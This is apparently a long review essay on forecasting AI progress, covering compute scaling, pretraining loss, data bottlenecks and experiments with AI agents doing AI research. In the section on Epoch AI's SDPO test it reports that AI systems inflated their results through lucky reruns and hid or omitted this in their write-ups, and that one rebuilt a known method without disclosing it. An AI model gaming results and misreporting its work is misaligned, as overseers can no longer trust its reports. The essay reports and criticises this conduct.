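If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, the efficiency of methods eventually grows λ/β times as fast. An estimate of this ratio for OpenAI is about 0.95. So if a company doubles both its training compute and its experiment compute, its methods eventually become 1.9 times as efficient, and effective compute grows 3.9-fold. The usual accounting would attribute 49% of this growth to methods. But in this model compute caused all of it, because without more experiments the methods would have almost stopped improving.

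It follows that if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. An AI that succeeds at month-long tasks 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that succeeds 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

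They checked one part of the model using two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods are the same and only the compute differs. Ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the slope was similar in both families, although it flattened somewhat for the largest models. This supports their assumption about training compute, but it doesn't test whether experiment compute drives better methods, which is the assumption that matters most here.

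Whitfill and colleagues say that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, because if researchers' thinking isn't an input, even a million AI researchers can't speed up progress. The forecast therefore describes the effect of a slowdown if no such explosion happens, and isn't evidence that one won't happen.

They also sketch a version with human researchers as a second input. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is this small only because human staff grow slowly. By the same equation, research labour growing on the order of tenfold a year could make up for the lost compute, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that AI research effort will grow faster than that. However, the equation assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1,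 so extra labour would help less if the true value is lower.

More recent data don't fit the simple version of the model well. The model is based on a time horizon that doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but METR's later analysis found that it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. That is about 60% faster, so the model implies that compute should have grown about 60% faster too. Yet Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Experiment compute may have grown fast enough to make up the difference, but companies rarely publish how much of it they use.

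## Knowledge or reasoning: what training loss, reinforcement learning and data show

In Patel and Han's small models, better training text improved efficiency more than better designs. AI ability might therefore be mostly absorbed knowledge. If so, progress should slow as developers run out of useful text, however clever their models are. If training also teaches models to reason, the models could do more with existing text and might eventually produce useful text of their own.

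### Facts and inference in the next token

Pretraining rewards both knowledge and reasoning. To complete "The capital of Burkina Faso is" with "Ouagadougou", a model must have learned the fact, because it can't work it out by reasoning. The sum "4,817 + 2,596 = 7,413" has probably appeared in few documents or none, so a model that has learned to add will predict the answer better than one that only remembers text. Predicting most text takes both. For example, to predict the next line of a computer program, a model has to know the programming language and keep track of what the earlier lines have done.

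The pretraining loss is the logarithmic forecasting score with its sign reversed, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calculates it by averaging over the tokens that actually came next. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its loss is

(0.105 + 0.693 + 2.303) / 3 ≈ 1.03.

Researchers also call this number log-perplexity. It measures compression too, because if the model gives a token probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to fit text into as few bits as possible, as Greene (2026) points out in *Compression and Intelligence*.

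An average can't show what kind of improvement lowered it. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a text need difficult inference, and a new model gives them a 50% chance where the old one gave 1%. The loss falls by

0.01 × ln 50 ≈ 0.039.

Another model has only learned more facts, which raise the probability it assigns to 10% of the tokens from 50% to 74%. Its loss falls by the same amount as the first model's, even though the first model may now solve problems it couldn't solve before.

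### The case for compression

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the intelligence of these models comes from compression. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers' many other techniques are mostly ways of harnessing the results of a much simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He proposes a perplexity-based benchmark for general intelligence that companies could share.

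Compression is likely to produce some reasoning, because rules save space whenever they cover many examples. A compressor that has learned to add, for instance, can store a million sums without their answers. Training therefore favors models that find such rules. But learning stock phrases and common spellings also saves space, and it takes little intelligence.

Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. The test text was code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. The models couldn't have memorized it, although having seen a lot of similar code would help. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

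These differences are larger than they look. A model with a loss of 0.91 gives the correct token a typical probability of 40%, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%. Over 100 tokens, the second model assigns the actual text a probability about three million times as high as the first does.

Still, Pachocki says he doesn't know what the next abilities will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers can expect a model with lower loss to be stronger, but they can't tell from the loss what it will be able to do.

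### Why did the loss start falling faster?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the new pace lasted, OpenAI could get from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range in five or six months. But the faster trend covers only about nine months, a short time for judging a trend.

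Part of the break could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of unseen code to test on. The graph may also not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but that change can't explain a break in 2026 because it came in 2024. Another criticism is that newer models train on more code, so they would improve more on a test made of code than on other text. Vladimir Ivanov studied openly available models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* and found that using code instead of web text made little difference to the results, though OpenAI's models could be an exception.

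If the acceleration is real, it may be a one-time recovery. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power it hadn't been able to use well before. The timing is plausible, because GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after that model and outsiders estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing than this one.

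One rival explanation is that AI had begun to speed up the research. In that case the acceleration should continue, whereas a recovery should end when the backlog runs out. The loss data can't yet distinguish the two explanations. They also don't show how much of the fall came from more computing power, so Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis.

### Different tokens, different scores

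Comparing one company's models with another's is harder still, because companies split text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Splitting the same text into more tokens leaves less uncertainty in each one. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8.

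Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem, and Ivanov made this kind of adjustment. But the companies also have to use the same test text for their curves to be comparable. Anthropic published its curve in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company used its own data and units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves.

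A company could also raise a model's loss without making the model less capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could be brilliant at everything else.

### The same loss and a much better model

Jared Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

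| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is a larger model that OpenAI released without the reasoning training it gave o1 and o3. It has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss as one another, with a smaller gap between their scores of 130, 133 and 140.

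This is some of the best evidence that AI ability isn't just stored knowledge. Raschka thinks pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model access it. If he is right, GPT-4o already had most of the knowledge o3 needed but couldn't use it as well. In this debate, intelligence includes the ability to use knowledge.

However, some of the 22 points come from o3 using more compute on each question, because it writes out long chains of reasoning before answering, which GPT-4o doesn't normally do. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

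The gains may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around that time on several measures, but not on one based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of task, which Epoch AI suggests may be the reason. A general improvement in thinking would probably have sped up progress there too.

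Pretraining remains necessary because reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will soon have successes to learn from, but one that solves it once in ten million attempts probably won't. Better prediction therefore lets reinforcement learning teach a model to solve more kinds of problems, and the two kinds of training partly complement each other.

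Ivanov tried to separate their contributions using 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with the same loss, the capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So about 52% of the progress (plausible range 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction. A gain of 6.9 points is equivalent to making training nearly three times as efficient, based on Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency.

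This calculation uses the release date to stand in for everything that isn't prediction. That includes distillation from stronger closed models, so some of the gain may come from knowledge taken from those models.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's capabilities index began rising about twice as fast that year, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's index sped up in the same way only in late 2025. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, so almost all of the company's progress in that period must have come after pretraining, as Mowshowitz concludes. The loss began to matter again in 2026, so Pachocki's view fits the latest models better than those in Kaplan's table.

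### Could a shortage of data stop an intelligence explosion?

Reinforcement learning also needs data, in the form of tasks with a reliable way to score the results. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson expects data shortages to slow a software intelligence explosion but would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

The most obvious objection is that today's AI learns slowly from examples. Automating the whole economy this way might take millions of recorded attempts at every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Davidson replies that companies would first automate AI research, and the resulting systems would invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. If 1,000 people in each occupation then recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience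 per occupation to learn from.

A second objection is that AI has always improved by using more data. Davidson answers that software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. But a method can reduce the compute a model needs without reducing the data. If a new method gives a model the same ability with half the parameters, for example, training takes half the compute but just as much text. Estimates of rising efficiency therefore don't show that models are getting better at learning from limited data. Davidson says it is unclear how much they have improved at this.

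His third concern is data quality. Developers now pay experts to demonstrate their work, and build practice tasks from existing software written by people. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist, which takes time and compute. Davidson thinks this would make every later step harder by about the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate. For example, if each step took 50% longer, three steps that would have taken 6, 4 and 2.7 months would take 9, 6 and 4. But if the slowdown grew with each step, from 1.5 times to 2.25 and then 3.4, all three would take about nine months and progress would not accelerate. Nobody has measured whether the slowdown is more likely to stay constant or grow.

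The last bottleneck, which Davidson calls a "paradigm tax", is the most relevant to whether AI ability is knowledge. By the time AI matches human researchers, it will have read millions of posts about transformers and billions of lines of code. When it invents a replacement for the transformer, no such material will exist for the new method. One AI-written paper wouldn't be enough to learn it from, because today's models learn such ideas from many examples in different contexts. AI could therefore match people at research on existing methods, then fall behind them once the research moves to methods it has invented.

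Davidson thinks AI could overcome this difficulty with new ideas by writing many examples itself or by learning more from each one.

### Does the reply assume what it has to show?

Davidson's main reply is that AI will invent better ways of learning. This would be circular as an argument that AI can automate AI research in the first place, because AI would have to get that far with the data-hungry methods it was supposed to replace. Davidson avoids this by treating the automation of AI research as a separate, earlier stage, and he grants that a lack of data might significantly delay it. There is plenty of code to learn from, but few records of good research taste, and what models learn through reinforcement learning still doesn't transfer very well to other tasks. Companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most of what researchers do.

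In the later stages, if AI becomes far better than people at AI research, it will probably find any better learning methods within reach. People learn many skills from far fewer examples than AI needs, which is evidence that such methods exist. But the human brain starts with whatever evolution built into it, so the comparison doesn't show how little data a newly designed system could learn from.

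Davidson is unsure whether training a model from scratch will ever be as data-efficient as human learning. He thinks other methods could make up for any shortfall, such as letting a model learn from experience on the job. They may, but each is still a research problem that he expects AI to solve.

### From AI research to everything else

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that automated AI research would lead quickly to superhuman ability in other fields. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practice, and that for most tasks the necessary data doesn't exist. The internet contains plenty of commentary on negotiation but almost no complete records of negotiators at work. Training on that commentary is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself.

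Reed asks how much progress AI would have made at programming, with the same researchers and chips, if the internet had never existed. He guesses that producing the missing examples would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labor. He thinks most occupations lack such examples now, and better learning methods don't help without data to learn from.

Reed doesn't think simulation would solve this. An AI in an isolated data center could test its successors on a simulated restaurant, but only real customers could show whether people would want to eat there. Their preferences don't exist as data until they make choices. Systems that improved themselves against simulations would score higher and higher without necessarily getting better at the real task. "Goodhart" in Reed's title refers to the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

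Davidson answers that learning methods transfer well to new tasks, although the networks they train transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a single learning program, mastered both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images and sound. The human brain evolved for hunting and gathering but can learn string theory. A company could develop a learning method on code and mathematics, then check whether it also worked on accounting software or a complicated computer game.

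Davidson's argument needs a method that works in many fields and learns from very little practice in each. AlphaZero is a weaker example of this than it looks. Its method transferred between games, but it had to learn chess from scratch by playing about 44 million games against itself. That much practice was possible only because a computer can apply the rules of chess perfectly and instantly, whereas no such simulator exists for running a restaurant.

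However, Reed's claim that there is no relevant data proves less than he suggests. A person starting a new job has no experience of it either, and gets some by doing it. An AI that learned as well as a good apprentice would need only a short period of practice, and its copies could pool their experience. Reed replies that AI researchers couldn't build such a learner in isolation, because they wouldn't have varied enough problems to tell a good method from a bad one. This argument is stronger, but digital tasks would give them at least some of the variety they needed.

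So the disagreement is mainly about how long AI would have to spend in each field. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Reed expects a long process of deploying AI in real businesses and collecting data there. As Davidson acknowledges, companies may also refuse to share their data. Even an AI that learns very well would then have to wait for it.

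### How far knowledge and intelligence can be separated

Pretraining adjusts all of a language model's parameters together, with no separate sets for facts and reasoning, so researchers can't simply delete the knowledge and measure the intelligence that remains. Knowledge and reasoning can also substitute for each other. A model that has seen a trick for solving a type of equation doesn't need to invent it, just as a chess master recognizes positions that a beginner has to work out.

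Knowledge and reasoning are easier to separate when only one changes. GPT-4o and o3 are a rough example, since they predict text nearly equally well but get very different results. Another approach is to put every fact a problem requires into the prompt. If a model that failed before now succeeds, it probably lacked knowledge. If it still fails, more facts are unlikely to help.

The transition to superhuman AI depends heavily on how well models handle subjects that people have written almost nothing about. A company could test this ability by training two similar models, one on text from before the invention of some AI technique and the other on text that also includes the tutorials and code that followed. It could then give both models the original paper and ask them to improve on the technique. If the first model did almost as well as the second, its success would come mainly from its ability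 to learn. A large gap would mean that much of AI's skill at research comes from familiarity with what people have already written, and that this skill could fade as AI changes the field.

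## Controlled experiments with AI systems as researchers

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. Figures like this from inside a company mix several causes together, because models, staff and chips can all change at once. In an experiment, researchers can give several AI agents (systems that run programs and work through many steps on their own) the same task, budget and tools and see where each one gets stuck. An agent whose code never runs lacks engineering skill. One with a promising idea but no chip time left to test it lacks compute. If an agent stops with half its budget unspent and a poor result, the trouble is probably its judgement.

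### Rediscovering a human method

Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which people had recently developed (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In SDPO, a language model teaches itself from its mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and no internet access. Epoch AI asked them to beat a strong existing method and compared any gain with SDPO's.

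On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both systems also inflated their results. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. The best of several identical runs beats a typical one by luck alone, so a useless method can look like a small success. The transcripts show that both systems recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model) and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention them. A company that relied on such researchers would need people to check all their work, which would use up some of the time it had saved.

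Before Epoch AI finished, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. This allows a rough comparison between systems with and without knowledge of the technique. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So the systems had trouble getting a good idea to work, as well as coming up with one.

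A single method is a small sample. An earlier study, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), withheld the methods of five published papers from an agent running on GPT-5 and found a wide gap between the agent's best performance and what it did reliably.

### Six days on an open question

Epoch AI told the systems which score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no such score. These were the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model trained to make predictions from tables is facing a different kind of data than before. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus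 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credit for chips. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug and a deadline extension. But the reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

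The agents started well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early approaches. They then tested these on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of that kind could work. An AI reviewer rejected the drafts in every round of revision, but both agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

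Compute wasn't the main limit, because both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also argues that compute isn't the bottleneck for automated research. Extended reasoning did help, though. In trial runs without it, the same model wrote papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the original authors.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, except that this agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days. It used most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left to test its best one properly. A larger budget might have helped, but so would better planning.

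Unlike Epoch AI's agents, these agents didn't inflate their results. They made bold claims at first but withdrew them when the evidence contradicted them, perhaps because there was no score to inflate.

The study is limited to two papers and five runs, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. The team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They also couldn't test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately restricted its abilities at frontier AI research. That restriction may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch AI's test.

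### When agents can score their own attempts

The results are very different when an agent can learn within an hour whether an idea worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), in small, openly available models. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to two days. In each attempt, an agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score on several benchmarks and shared the result with the others.

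The best methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents never saw, for all ten problems, and they still worked on larger models. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it.

This wasn't an equal contest, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Suppose a single attempt has only a 2% chance of beating the best human idea, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 150 succeeds is

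1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

With five attempts it would be about 10%. So the agents could have won with ideas that were mostly worse than the researchers'. When scoring is fast, trying many ordinary ideas can achieve as much as trying a few good ones. Trying many is affordable because an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from a researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents also didn't need much variety in their methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach the agents took from the existing literature.

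In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher than Sonnet on the capabilities index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet raised that version's score on a test of the ten behaviours to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. A system therefore doesn't have to be more capable than its successor to help train it, at least when someone has already built the test.

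Anthropic has published other comparisons of this kind, including two in *When AI builds itself*. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's summary of the work by Chen and colleagues.

| Task | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | 4 times as fast, after 4–8 hours | 52 times as fast |
| Training a strong model with a weaker one as its supervisor | 23% of the possible gain, in about a week | 97%, in 800 hours of agent time |
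| Making a model less deceptive | 20% of the possible gain | 85% |

The first row also shows the effect of better models on a fixed task. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. Less than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. The result in the second row is less certain because it didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. In both experiments, people chose the problem and how to score it.

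METR found a similar division in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. Their time horizon reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

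AI systems can beat people in an experiment without speeding up a whole field. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected the public records for seven optimization problems, such as compressing text and training a small language model quickly. By August 2026 none showed a clear acceleration, even though AI had contributed to two of them. Public records are harder to beat than the people in the controlled experiments, who had only hours or days, because a record may contain years of work by many specialists.

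### Testing research taste

Research taste, which most economic models leave out, is hard to test because there is seldom an agreed right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) relies on the opinions of experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety projects, and the researchers scored them out of five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose scorers were confident. Other researchers would prefer the higher-scored proposal an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Fable 5, preferred it 60% of the time.

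Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, although both were among the best models at other work. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 were among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suggest this is because models shown two proposals for the same question focus too much on how well each one answers it.

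Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. But the scores show no clear sign that taste improves along with models' other abilities.

Anthropic's own test seems to contradict this. From sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's was judged better 64% of the time in April 2026.

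Both results could be right. Anthropic chose moments when the human had made a mistake, and says the test therefore isn't a like-for-like comparison. Suppose a researcher makes a good choice 80% of the time and a model does so only 60% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model will make a good choice at 60% of the moments when the researcher went wrong, so it will win most of the comparisons despite worse judgement overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone, because every model faced the same moments.

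The tests also require different skills. Choosing the next step when a training run is crashing is mostly a matter of diagnosing the problem from information already available, while judging a proposal requires predicting how months of work will turn out.

The two tests also define correctness differently. TASTE scores a model on its agreement with researchers, so a model with better taste than the researchers would lose points for it. The judge in Anthropic's test had the results of the researcher's choice but could only estimate where the model's suggestion would have led. Because the judge was a copy of Claude, it might also favor suggestions that sound like its own.

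*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses 80 comparisons from 19 machine-learning papers to describe how models' preferences differ from those of the papers' authors. When models disagreed, they often preferred scaling up a result or checking how widely it applied. The study doesn't treat anyone's choice as correct, so its results don't show whether a model's taste is good.

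Another way to avoid relying on opinions is to compare AI proposals with what the field does next. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the work that researchers published in 2026. The models found many of the tasks and general methods that the field took up but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also thought the AI proposals were less likely to succeed. Those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so the models weren't just seeing opportunities that people had missed.

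### The weak point comes after the first idea

AI does best where it gets a quick score and can easily try again, and worse where someone has to decide what is worth doing. But a score isn't enough by itself, since Epoch AI's systems had one and still found almost nothing. They had to match the improvement a team of specialists had made to a strong existing method, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents had to beat ideas that nobody had been able to revise.

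The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study and the models in *IdeaTaste* did badly at turning a direction into a definite plan and at working out whether a disappointing result meant that the idea was wrong or that the test was too weak. Fable 5.1 had the same trouble when it abandoned SDPO, a method that works. "Choosing the question" isn't quite the right name for this weakness either, because the agents started with sensible hypotheses and the models found sensible directions. Judgement at this later stage would affect how much a company gets from its chips, since an agent that gives up too early wastes the experiments it has already run.

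It isn't clear how far the newest models share this weakness. Epoch AI's published test doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and Kirgis and colleagues ran theirs before Fable 5.2 came out. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee when tried on tasks its own staff do. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), those tasks include graphic design as well as planning research projects, so the overall result is only weak evidence about research judgement in particular.

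### Varying the model and the compute separately

None of the main experiments varies model quality and experiment compute independently, so we can't use them to compare the value of the two. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, comes close to varying model quality alone. It randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the better model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that a smarter assistant helps when everything else stays the same, though the task was easy to score and people were available to supply judgement.

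*Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) varied both the model and the amount of feedback on a toy problem. An agent had to work out an AI judge's hidden preferences by submitting attempts and seeing their scores. Fable 5 did better than every other model when it could see only a few scores. With the most feedback, it improved no further and ended up at about the level of Opus 4.6. In this experiment, intelligence mattered more when feedback was scarce. Real research might differ, because it involves discovering much more than a judge's preferences.

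A more decisive experiment would repeat Epoch AI's test with, say, three models of different ability and budgets of 300, 3,000 and 30,000 GPU-hours. For each human method, five runs of each combination would make 45 runs and use about 500,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1.5 million at $3 an hour. That is a lot for an academic group, though very little for a leading AI company. The methods would have to come from unpublished papers, as in Kirgis and colleagues' study, so that newer models couldn't have read them. Each model would need the same allowance for its own reasoning. The experimenters would also have to retrain every winning method themselves, to remove any gains from lucky reruns.

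If all three models improved with more chips and did equally well at each budget, compute would be the limit. If extra chips made no difference but better models made more progress, the limit would be the quality of the thinking. The most likely result is in between, and it would show how much compute a more capable model can replace. *TasteVal* estimates that 4.6 more points on the capabilities index double the progress from the same experiments. If progress is also roughly proportional to compute, a model about 15 points higher should get as far with 300 GPU-hours as the weaker one does with 3,000, and this experiment could test that prediction.

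A cheaper first trial could use a task Prime Intellect already runs, in which many models compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. The agents start from a method that takes 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record is 2,600. But this would measure only the kind of work that AI already does well. To include the harder part, the experimenters could give agents a model with several weaknesses and let them choose which to work on. Researchers who don't know which AI model did the work or what its budget was would then judge the findings.

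## Observation inside AI companies: what is speeding up the work

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast comes from eleven weeks of work inside the company, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published assessment, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

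### How much faster the index is rising

METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index and found that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one version of the calculation. Other reasonable versions give values from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that the pace has about doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

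The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The ratio also depends on the starting pace. If one company went from 10 points a year to 19 and another went from 14 to 19, both would now be equally fast, but the first would have accelerated 1.9-fold and the second only 1.4-fold. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR acknowledges that Anthropic's slow past progress could have pushed the estimate up.

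Another possibility is that Claude Mythos was much better than its predecessors but the pace of progress otherwise stayed the same. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this explanation. A larger model could produce a one-time jump like this without making anyone's research faster. However, the unreleased models in METR's data don't fit this explanation.

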